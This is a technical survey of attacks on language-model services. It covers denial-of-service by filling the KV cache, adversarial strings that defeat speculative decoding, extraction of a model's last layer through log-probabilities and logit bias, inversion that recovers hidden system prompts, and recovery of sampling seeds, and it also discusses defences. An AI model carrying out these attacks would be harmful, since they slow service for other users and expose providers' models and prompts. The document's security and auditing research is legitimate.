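Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for prompts that make commercial services in the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families give very long answers, and found them using only the length of each reply as a guide. They measured the harm to a service on a private server with 16 Ascend processors, where five such requests a minute made replies up to 100 times slower and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

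### Why a long answer barely delays other people

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The team ran Qwen3-8B under vLLM with a batch size of 16, and requests that provoke very long answers made up 50% to 75% of the traffic. Other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%, and each later token took about 5 milliseconds (7%) longer.

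Continuous batching explains most of this. A long answer occupies one of the 16 places, while other requests enter and leave the remaining 15 as usual. Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacking request delays other people's first token by at most its own prefill time divided by the number of places. With a 100-millisecond prefill and 16 places, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds, however long the answer gets. Later tokens slow down a little because every decode step reads the KV caches of all the running requests.

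The estimate assumes that the server has spare places and spare memory, but enough long answers will use up the memory. In the paper's main experiments, even the older attacks, which only try to provoke long answers, did this, and some of these attacks then delayed other users by many seconds. Running out of memory probably also explains the *ThinkTrap* result, since Li and colleagues report that their requests filled the server's memory.

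### Filling the memory, then forcing the engine to repeat work

Every token that a request produces adds keys and values to the KV cache, and the engine normally keeps them until the request ends. Suppose the cache has room for 100,000 tokens and twelve attacking requests have reached 8,000 tokens each, leaving room for 4,000. If the next request in the queue needs 5,000, it has to wait. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, so a 50-token question behind it also waits, even though it would fit.

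Wang and colleagues call this stage "Fill". The next stage, "Squeeze", affects requests that are already running. Each running request needs more memory with every token, and when none is left, the scheduler suspends the most recently admitted request. The version of vLLM they tested discards that request's KV cache and puts the request back at the front of the queue. To resume it, the engine must reprocess the prompt and the output so far. A few extra tokens from the attacker can therefore make the engine reprocess thousands of another customer's tokens. The attacker keeps the memory almost full, so this happens repeatedly.

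To do this cheaply, the attacker needs to know how full the memory is. Decode steps take longer as the cache fills, so the attacker can estimate memory use from the gaps between tokens in its own replies. On the test server, a classifier picked the correct band of memory use, out of ten, 87% of the time. The attacker can then send its expensive requests when the memory has room, and pause when the scheduler might suspend the attacker's requests.

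The table shows the average time to first token for ordinary users, with Fill and Squeeze using plain-text requests for long answers.

| Model | No attack | Most harmful older attack | Fill and Squeeze | Slowdown from no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 742 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 11.05 s | 75 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 68 times |

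The paper's headline slowdown of 75 to 742 times excludes the DeepSeek model, on which an older attack did more damage than this version of Fill and Squeeze. The slowdown also depends on other users' traffic. On Qwen3-8B, it fell from 75 times to 41 times when that traffic consisted of longer conversations.

In the headline comparison with older attacks, Fill and Squeeze made each output token 1.5 to 4 times slower than they did, at 30% to 40% lower cost. Compared with no attack, the time per output token rose by a factor of 5.6 on Qwen3-8B, 3.6 on Gemma and 2.4 on the DeepSeek model. When Fill and Squeeze used the same prompts as one of the older attacks, it cost 54% less on Qwen3-8B and 32% less on Gemma, but about the same on the DeepSeek model. Every Fill and Squeeze run in these main tests cost the attacker less than a dollar.

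Both stages of the attack add to the delay. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the full attack raised the average wait to 12.1 seconds. Filling the memory without the careful timing raised it to 3.6 seconds, and small requests alone caused no delay.

SGLang seems easier to block. When it admits a request, it reserves memory for up to 4,096 tokens that the model hasn't generated yet, so its memory fills up sooner. On Gemma, one of the older attacks delayed the first token by 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. An attacker targeting SGLang may not need to track its memory use.

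### From one graphics processor to a large service

The results in the table come from a single L40S graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, running vLLM 0.11.2 with first-come-first-served admission and no limit on any customer's share of the cache. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over eight processors, an attack of the same strength no longer worked. A stronger attack might work, but it would cost the attacker more. Other customers' traffic can offset part of that cost by filling some of the memory. In a replay of recorded traffic, this made the attack 40% cheaper at busy times.

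With an industry partner, the researchers watched a production deployment of a much larger model, based on Qwen3-235B-A22B, to see whether token timings still revealed memory use. They did not attack this or any other live service. A classifier trained on one copy of the model was right 77% of the time on that copy, and 68% when a gateway alternated requests between two copies. So an outsider could probably still estimate how full such a service's memory is. Filling it would be harder, because each copy has its own cache memory. An attacker whose requests were spread over 50 copies would have to fill all 50 to delay everyone.

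### Making the large model reject its proposals

Attackers can also increase the computation needed for each token by interfering with speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens for the large model to check. The large model accepts more of these tokens when the two models agree, so the attacker looks for text on which they disagree.

The formula behind the bursts in streamed answers also shows how much the attacker can gain. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, derived it for $k$ proposals, each of which the large model accepts independently with probability $a$. Besides the large model's own token, the first proposal adds one with probability $a$ and the second with probability $a^2$, because the large model must accept both, and so on. The expected number of tokens per check is therefore

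$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^k=\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

With five proposals and $a=0.8$, this is $(1-0.262)/0.2$, or about 3.69 tokens. With $a=0.2$, it is $(1-0.00006)/0.8$, or about 1.25. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 800 passes through the large model at $a=0.2$, compared with 271 at $a=0.8$.

Each pass still produces at least one token, so the attacker can do no more than remove the benefit of speculation and waste the proposer's time. If each proposal takes a twentieth as long as a pass, five proposals and a check take as long as 1.25 ordinary passes. At $a=0.8$ the service runs 2.95 times as fast as it would without speculation. At $a=0.2$ speculation gives no speedup, and below that it slows the service.

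Several teams found this weakness independently in 2026, including Sun, Dai and colleagues in *Mistletoe*. All the attacks here add a short string of tokens to the prompt, and the attacker needs full access to a copy of the large model to find a string that works.

In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a five-token string on school mathematics problems. The string reduced their 14-billion-parameter model's output from 6.03 to 3.68 tokens per check and raised the average time per answer by 62%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds. Accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. The same string made programming answers take 142% longer, but slower decoding accounts for an increase of only about 44%. The rest probably came from longer answers. The largest loss of speed, 76.9%, was on EAGLE-3, whose proposer uses the large model's internal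 features.

*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) describes strings that make speculative decoding less effective when they appear in a model's input. The attacker doesn't have to be a customer. A news publisher, for instance, could put such a string in an article that somebody else's service later summarises. Jones and colleagues searched for one string for each kind of task and tried it on new texts, using the model Vicuna-13B and seven methods of speculation. On average, the speed-up from speculation fell by 12.2% for programming, 18.0% for mathematics and 36.8% for summaries. The worst case was EAGLE-3 on summaries, where tokens per check fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes. Decoding was still 1.42 times as fast as without speculation, but at temperature 1 it was slightly slower than without speculation.

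The teams disagree about whether the attack can go unnoticed. Answers reportedly stayed largely intact in both *Mistletoe* and the mathematics test above. In *Speedbumps*, however, the worst attack also cut a standard score for summary quality from 24.2 to 9.7. When Jones and colleagues penalised changes to the model's output on mathematics problems, most of their attacks restored 70% to 93% of the missing accuracy but lost 66% to 95% of their effect on tokens per check. The attacker's position may explain some of the difference. *Mistletoe* fits a new string to each prompt, while a publisher has to use one string for every reader and can't choose the instructions around it.

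These strings also depend on the model. With the variant that did best on summaries, strings made for one size of Vicuna kept only 12% to 43% of their effect on another size, so the attack is unlikely to work on a closed model. Jones and colleagues didn't attack a deployed service, and they ran one request at a time, so they couldn't measure the effect on other customers. In a shared batch, most of the delay should fall on the attacked request, since the others keep their own accepted proposals. But a request that needs three times as many steps also holds its cache memory about three times as long, which would help an attacker who is trying to fill the cache.

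### Quotas, fair queues and switching speculation off

Limiting requests per minute does little when an attacker sends requests that each take a lot of computation. The *ThinkTrap* attack used five requests a minute, half of what Li and colleagues describe as a typical commercial limit. An attacker with several accounts can also stay below the limit on each one.

A memory quota protects the shared cache directly. If the cache holds 100,000 tokens and no customer may occupy more than 20,000, one attacker can't fill it. The provider has to apply the quota to each paying customer rather than each account, because otherwise an attacker could fill the cache with five accounts. A strict quota wastes memory when the only active customer has a very long document.

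Shumailov and colleagues proposed cutting off any request that uses far more computing resources than normal. Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this would help. They ran the model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, though it tends to stop early anyway, and their attack didn't delay the first token. The time per output token still rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds. A low limit would also stop honest customers from getting the long answers they need for work on large programs.

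Fair queuing divides the server's work among customers, so a customer who sends a lot mostly delays their own requests. The scheduler could also let a small request go ahead of a large one that doesn't fit. Wang and colleagues expect these changes to remove most of the waiting caused by Fill, but they haven't tested them. Requests that are already running would still hold their memory, so output could remain slow. If small requests go ahead too often, customers with long prompts could also wait indefinitely. Suspending the request that uses the most memory, instead of the newest one, would stop the attacker's requests more often, but it would sometimes stop a customer's request with a long document.

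Filters that look for unnatural text may catch the strings used against speculative decoding, but they won't catch Fill and Squeeze when it uses ordinary requests for long answers. Sending tokens in groups, which also helps against eavesdroppers, would hide the timing signal that the attacker uses to estimate memory use. This would make the attack less efficient, but it would still be possible.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of speculative decoding proposals that the large model accepts, and switching speculation off for a request when that share drops sharply. The attacked request would then run at ordinary speed, which is close to what the attacker wanted, but the server would stop wasting work on rejected proposals and other requests would keep their speed-up. The provider still needs enough hardware to serve the attacked requests without speculation, so Jones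 and colleagues advise operators not to rely on its savings when they process untrusted text.

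## What do token probabilities and bias settings reveal about a hidden model or prompt?

The attacks on speculative decoding need a copy of the large model, which the makers of closed models keep secret. But a customer can work out part of a closed model from its outputs if the interface returns token probabilities or accepts logit biases. The same features can also help recover a hidden prompt.

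### Why outputs reveal the width of a model

Just before a language model chooses a token, it has condensed everything it has read into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h$. Its last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

$$z=Wh.$$

The number $d$, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Its 32,000 logits therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers and can't vary independently.

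A model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows the effect. Suppose its last layer is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three prompts might then give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

A customer who sees only the logits can see that, in every row, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. The same pattern holds however many prompts the customer sends.

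In general, the attacker makes the logits from $n$ prompts the columns of a matrix $Q$. If the columns of $H$ are the matching hidden states, then $Q=WH$. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor, and $W$ has only $d$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $d$. Each new prompt normally raises the rank by one until it reaches $d$.

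Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction, and sorts them from largest to smallest. For the three prompts above, they are 14.2, 3.5 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a very small number, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

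In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the width of the hidden state in six open models. Five of the estimates were within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they found 757, although its hidden state has 768 numbers, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Storing Llama's weights at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not hide its width.

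The logits also reveal most of what is in $W$. Put the logits for A and B side by side:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\\4&3\\5&0\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker now has $W$ multiplied by a small matrix $G$ that only the provider knows. The attacker can't work out $G$ from the outputs, because a model with the last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}h$ would produce the same logits. With a real model, the attacker uses the singular value decomposition to build a matrix of the form $WG$ from all the prompts at once, which reduces the effect of rounding errors.

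In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, $W$ contains 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which are not linear. They see no immediate practical use for the layer, but its width gives a rival a clue to the model's total size.

### From five probabilities to every logit

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to up to 300 tokens.

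A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that reply. Subtracting one log-probability from another therefore gives the difference between the two logits. The attacker takes the most likely token as a reference, $R$, and adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens to bring them into the top five. If $y$ stands for the log-probabilities that come back, each of the four tokens satisfies

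$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B.$$

For example, suppose the bias is 30 and the reply lists log probabilities of −1.5 for the biased token and −11 for the reference token. The biased token's original logit, relative to the reference token's, is then −1.5 + 11 − 30 = −20.5. The rank argument also applies to these differences.

At four tokens per query, measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. An attacker who wants only the width can skip most of the vocabulary, as long as they measure more than $d$ tokens.

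Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024, with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

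OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI also helped compare the extracted last layer with the real one for ada and babbage. After allowing for the unknown matrix $G$, the typical error was below 0.0007. On the open models, random weights would have given an error of about 0.02. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the other three models and deleted the data from the attack.

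OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out. OpenAI stopped biases from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, so the calculation above no longer worked.

### Searching with text alone

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can measure logits without seeing any probabilities if the service accepts biases and a temperature of zero. The attacker looks for the smallest bias that gives another token the highest logit, so that the model picks it instead.

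Suppose the model answers "Paris", and the logit for "Lyon" is 5.3 lower. The attacker doesn't know this number but assumes that it is below 16, and halves the range with each query:

| Bias on "Lyon" | Answer | The difference lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lyon | 0 and 8 |
| 4 | Paris | 4 and 8 |
| 6 | Lyon | 4 and 6 |
| 5 | Paris | 5 and 6 |
| 5.5 | Lyon | 5 and 5.5 |
| 5.25 | Paris | 5.25 and 5.5 |

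A few more queries would bring the attacker close to 5.3, which means that "Lyon" is about 1/200 as likely as "Paris". After finding the difference $g_i$ for every token $i$, the attacker can calculate all the probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-g_i}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j}}.$$

A simple search takes 17 queries to narrow one token's logit from a range of 100 to a range of 0.001, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 1.7 million queries for a single prompt. Carlini and colleagues found a faster method that biases many tokens at once. The token the model returns must have a biased logit at least as high as every other token's, so each answer narrows the range for many tokens. Their best version needed 3.7 queries per token and was more precise than a simple search with ten queries per token.

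OpenAI's change therefore made extraction more expensive without ruling it out. Carlini and colleagues put the difference at about a factor of ten.

A service can leak other tokens' probabilities even if it reports only the top token's probability and lets customers lower other logits by exactly 1. If the top token has a probability of 50% and another has 10%, lowering the other token's logit by 1 raises the top token's probability to 53.4%. An attacker can calculate the 10% from that rise, although small rounding errors matter more with such a restricted interface.

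Removing the bias setting altogether would stop all these searches. A provider could instead let customers submit a list of tokens to ban, so they could still exclude unwanted words. At temperature zero, a customer could learn the order of the tokens by repeatedly banning the most likely one, but could not learn the differences between their logits.

Other defences keep the bias setting. A provider can add noise to the logits, which makes the answers somewhat worse, or limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. To enforce that limit against someone with several accounts, the provider would have to track every user's prompts. Carlini and colleagues also made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with small random numbers. This hides the true width with little effect on the model's predictions.

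### Recovering a hidden prompt

The probabilities for the next token also depend on the text that came before, including a service's hidden system prompt, so they carry information about that prompt even when the most likely token does not. Morris and colleagues replaced one word in a passage with a synonym and could still detect the effect on the probabilities many words later.

"Language Model Inversion" describes an inverter, a model trained to reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities. Its training data was about 2.3 million instructions, each paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave for all 32,000 possible next tokens. The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts exactly from the base model and 23% from the chat version. Many of the other reconstructions had the right form but the wrong names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became one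 about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

This inverter needs almost the whole distribution, since very unlikely tokens carry much of the information. An attacker who can see only the top few tokens has to use the bias settings to recover the rest.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the rank argument to reduce that work. In the model with four tokens, anyone who knows the pattern can calculate the last two logits from the first two. In a real model, slightly more than $d$ log-probabilities contain the same information as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 4,600 values instead of 100,277. The 4,600 figure relies on an outside estimate of the width that OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish.

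The saving lets the attacker observe the probabilities at many steps of the answer, which may reveal different parts of the prompt. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. Nazir and colleagues took the text-only method from earlier work as a comparison.

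| Method | What the attacker sees | General instructions | Programming requests | Requests from a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 32,000 probabilities at one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Text-only method | Answers, no probabilities | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, one step | About 4,200 log-probabilities | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 steps | About 4,200 log-probabilities per step | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

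Compression alone therefore kept the recovery rate for general instructions about the same while using an eighth of the data. The large improvement came from watching more steps, and at 64 steps the attacker needs about 270,000 values, over eight times as many as Morris and colleagues used.

The inverter did worse on a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct. With 32 steps, it recovered 33% of general instructions and 22% of programming requests. Nazir and colleagues think Llama 3's more thorough safety training may be the reason.

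They also tested system prompts, the most likely target of such an attack. They measured the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, with 100 being a perfect match. Recovered general instructions to Llama 2 Chat scored 89, but recovered prompts from two collections of system prompts scored only 38 and 34. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

Another obstacle with a closed model is that the inverter has to learn from that model's own outputs. At 4,600 values per step, 16 steps and 2 million prompts, the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo would be about 150 billion log-probabilities. Training on an open model instead doesn't work well. An inverter that scored 84 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 47 on the 13-billion version and 38 on Mistral 7B, a model from another company. The text-only method scored 61 on Mistral.

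The attacker also needs a service that hides the prompt but lets users see probabilities or set biases. Many chatbots give their users neither.

### What rounding adds

All these searches measure differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would change neither the model's probabilities nor which token scores highest under any set of biases, so in exact arithmetic no query could reveal the 5. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal it, even when the service returns only the chosen token.

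Their example compares two pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). The logits in each pair differ by 2, so if these are the only tokens, both pairs give probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and $4+3\times2^{-21}$ to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would then win in both cases, by about 0.0000014.

A computer using 32-bit numbers can't represent every value. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can store are $2^{-19}$ apart, but from 32 to 64 the spacing doubles to $2^{-18}$. The result of each addition goes to the nearest number available:

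| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token with its bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, exact sum | $32+3\times2^{-21}$ | $31.875+3\times2^{-21}$ |
| Spacing just above the first token's value | $2^{-18}$ | $2^{-19}$ |
| Second token after rounding | 32 | $31.875+2^{-19}$ |
| Winner | Tie | Second token |

Above 32, the extra $3\times2^{-21}$ is three eighths of the spacing between floating-point values, so rounding removes it. Below 32, it is three quarters of the spacing, so it rounds up to a full step. If the software breaks ties by choosing the first token, a different token wins in each case.

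The attacker can find the exact values of two logits by pushing them across a power of two and watching where the rounding changes. This takes at most 52 queries if the attacker already knows a suitable range for them. Earlier attacks reveal the differences between logits, so the attacker can then calculate all the others from one exact value.

It also recovers a missing part of the extracted last layer. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of $W$ shifts all the logits for a prompt equally, so attacks that measure only differences between logits can't detect that shared row. Chen and Gong recovered the row for a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64. The typical error in the weights was 0.19 without the shared row and about one millionth with it. Only the matrix $G$ remained unknown.

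Nearly all of the roughly 14,300 queries for each prompt went to finding the differences, and less than 2% went to finding the exact logits. At about 27 queries per token, the attack would take some 11 billion queries on a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096.

Chen and Gong tested the search for exact logits on 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. With a single assumed range for each model, the search gave the right values for 504 of 704 prompts and wrong ones for 103. An adaptive version, which tried several ranges and token pairs, solved 632 prompts without a mistake. It solved the remaining 72 after Chen and Gong raised the bias limit above 100 for two models. On their own servers running vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp (another open-source engine), the adaptive version solved all 128 test prompts with each engine, using an average of about 119 queries.

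These results depend on the logits staying exactly the same from one query to the next. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size from one to four, 15 of the 16 pairs they recovered changed. Batch sizes vary constantly on a busy commercial service, and nobody has shown that the attack works on such a service.

The additional information is also of little use to an attacker, since two models that differ only in the shared row always give the same probabilities. The result matters more as a warning that an interface can be safe in theory and still leak information because of how the software does arithmetic.

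The engine can prevent this leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before it adds the biases. Both pairs in the example then become (0, −2). In tests with 9,216 random sets of biases, this fix never changed the chosen token. Subtracting after the biases are added doesn't help, because the rounding has already happened. The fix leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so the older attacks still work.

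### What interfaces still offer

In late 2026, the settings OpenAI allows depend on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists logit biases from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the log-probability settings unless they turn reasoning off, which they can do with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with the stronger GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide's list of settings to remove doesn't include logit bias, so it is unclear from the guide whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol accept it.

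The documentation doesn't always match what developers get. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer found that an earlier chat model would not return log-probabilities but accepted biases and a choice of temperature, which are the settings the text-only search needs.

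Other services still list both features in their documentation. Weights & Biases, for example, includes biases and log-probabilities in the specification of its chat interface. Foerster and colleagues obtained log-probabilities through OpenRouter. Companies that run open models themselves can turn these features on in common serving software, but the last layer of an open model is already public.

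### What auditors lose

Log-probabilities let an auditor measure how likely a model is to give a rare answer. Suppose a harmful answer begins with a particular token, which the model chooses once in 1,000 times. If that token is among the 20 that the service reports, a single reply shows its probability. Without log-probabilities, the auditor would need about 100,000 replies to estimate the rate to within 10%. Log-probabilities also provide evidence of which model a service is running.

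Researchers also use biases for legitimate purposes, such as making a model follow a fixed format or imitating the effect of further training. Prompt recovery can help auditors too. Morris and colleagues point out that secret prompts make models harder to scrutinise and regulate, and Nazir and colleagues suggest that inversion could help to detect malicious ones.

The security gained by withdrawing log-probabilities seems modest by comparison. The known attacks extract only one layer of the model, and the text-only method recovers some prompts without any probabilities. Providers may be more concerned about competitors imitating the model, which is easier with probabilities because they show how it ranked the possible tokens at each step.

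A provider could keep much of the benefit by reporting log-probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens, calculated without any biases, and replacing biases with a list of banned tokens. Auditors could then measure common and moderately rare answers, though they would still need a great many samples for answers outside the top 20. An attacker would lose the efficient way to measure the whole vocabulary.

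Providers can also give selected researchers more access, as OpenAI did for Carlini and colleagues. But an auditor who needs the company's permission can't check its model independently. OpenAI has also withdrawn log-probabilities from its most capable models, where outside checks matter most.

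## Can the random numbers behind sampling be recovered or controlled?

The engine uses a random number to pick each token from the possible ones. Anyone who knows how likely each token was can infer something about that number from the text. An attacker who recovered the numbers could reproduce the model's output, or dictate it if they could also control the numbers.

### How a draw picks a token

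One common sampling method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first covers the interval from 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8, and the third 0.8 to 1. The engine draws a random number and picks the token whose interval contains it, so a draw of 0.62 picks the second token. An observer who knows the probabilities and sees the second token learns that the draw lay between 0.5 and 0.8.

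A single interval rules out few possibilities, but the generator computes every draw from one seed. With a 32-bit seed there are only $2^{32}$ possible sequences of draws, about 4.3 billion. The observer can run the generator from every seed and discard those whose first draw falls outside the first interval, then check the second draw, and so on. A wrong seed passes each check with a probability equal to the interval's width, which is the probability of the chosen token. If the tokens had probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the number of wrong seeds left is about

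$$2^{32}\times p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n.$$

The second token in the example cuts the list to 1.3 billion. How long the rest takes depends on how predictable the text is:

| Probability of each chosen token | Tokens needed to leave about one wrong seed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 211 |
| 0.99 | 2,207 |

With ten more tokens that each had a probability of 0.5, the chance that any wrong seed survives would fall to about one in a thousand. A token with a probability of 1 rules out no seeds, because any random number would select it.

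### Recovering seeds from real text

Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, tested this search on six open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, running under llama.cpp. They generated 750 texts of up to 500 tokens, each from a random 32-bit seed, and searched all $2^{32}$ candidate seeds using the exact prompt and settings. A search succeeded only if the correct seed was the only candidate left within 100 seconds.

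It recovered 84.5% of the seeds, in 34 seconds on average on one H200 graphics processor. Results ranged from 76.8% for Gemma 3 to 93.6% for Llama 3.2, but the kind of text mattered more:

| Kind of text | Seeds recovered | Tokens with only one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Answers to medical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
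| Program code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

The last column comes from a larger set of texts by the same models. Code contains many brackets, keywords and indents that the model could hardly have written differently. The gap between medical answers and German news is harder to explain this way, though the column leaves out tokens that were merely very likely.

Splitting the text back into tokens was also difficult, because a model can write "Hello" as one token or as "Hell" and "o", and the two versions use different numbers of draws. The search followed every possible split and dropped a branch once no seed fitted it. In 44 of the 116 failures, the search had too many branches to finish in time. In the other 72, no branch ended with a single seed.

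### When the prompt is unknown

Without the prompt, the observer can compute only approximate intervals, and even the right seed will miss some of them. Mächtle and colleagues therefore chose the seed that hit the most intervals. With an empty prompt in place of the real one, the approximate intervals covered 68% of the true ones on average. Asking GPT-4o to guess the prompt didn't improve on this, giving 67%.

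A simplified calculation shows how much text this takes. Suppose each interval covers half the range, so a wrong seed hits half of them by chance, while the right seed hits 68%. In a text of 100 tokens, the right seed scores about 68, but the highest-scoring of 4.3 billion wrong seeds scores around 80. In a text of 600 tokens, the right seed scores highest, with about 408 against about 375 for the best wrong one.

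In the measurements, seed recovery almost never worked with 100 tokens, improved most between 300 and 600, and reached 100% for most combinations of model and text by 600 to 800. For code, the search never recovered the seeds of two of the models. Each search took about 12 seconds. The percentages seem to rest on at most ten texts per combination, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 74%.

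The test also used a temperature of 1.1, which makes recovery easier because lower temperatures widen the intervals of the most likely tokens. In a separate test with only a million candidate seeds, recovery succeeded 66% to 74% of the time at temperature 1.1, 42% to 46% at 0.7, and never at 0.1.

The method that works without the prompt also requires the engine to use one draw per token. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a total of $p$. When a single token reaches that total, as "Obama" probably would after "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", llama.cpp skips the draw. Observers need the prompt to tell where this happens, and without it they soon lose track of which draw belongs to which token.

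### What a caller of a closed service lacks

The observer needs the complete, unedited text and the model's probabilities for it, which depend on the prompt. The observer must also know the sampling settings, the random number generator and how the engine turns draws into tokens. Someone who publishes text from an open model running under llama.cpp's default settings may reveal all of this except the prompt.

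Mächtle and colleagues tested only models running on their own machines. A caller of a closed service knows its own prompt and some of the settings, but not any hidden instructions placed before the prompt. It usually doesn't know which random number generator the service uses, and it has no copy of the model. OpenAI still offers 20 log-probabilities per position on some models. These might be enough to locate a sampled token's interval if the engine orders tokens from most to least likely, but not otherwise, because the interval's position depends on the probability of every token ahead of it in the order. Small rounding differences between batches can also shift an interval's edge, and in the exact search, a single draw on the wrong side of an edge eliminates the right seed.

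vLLM draws a separate random number for every candidate token, divides each token's probability by its number and picks the token with the largest result. Mächtle and colleagues say their search also works on this method, but they report no success rates. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the global seed is 0 unless the operator changes it, and the operator can't leave it unset. An attacker may therefore know the seed, but on a busy server would still have to work out how many random numbers other customers' requests had already used.

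Some services let the caller choose the seed. The model provider Cohere says that repeating a seed produces the same tokens, while OpenAI promises only a "best effort" and has deprecated the setting. Callers who choose the seed don't need to recover it, but knowing it can help them check what the provider ran.

### What a recovered seed is worth

An observer seems to gain little from recovering the seed behind ordinary text, since they already have the text. The seed search could confirm a guess at a hidden prompt, because in a long text a wrong prompt should leave no seed that fits every interval. Mächtle and colleagues didn't test this.

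A short seed is more dangerous when someone relies on the output being unpredictable. Suppose an application asks a model for a random password and the engine starts each request from a new 32-bit seed. For a given model, prompt and settings, there are at most 4.3 billion possible passwords, however long they are.

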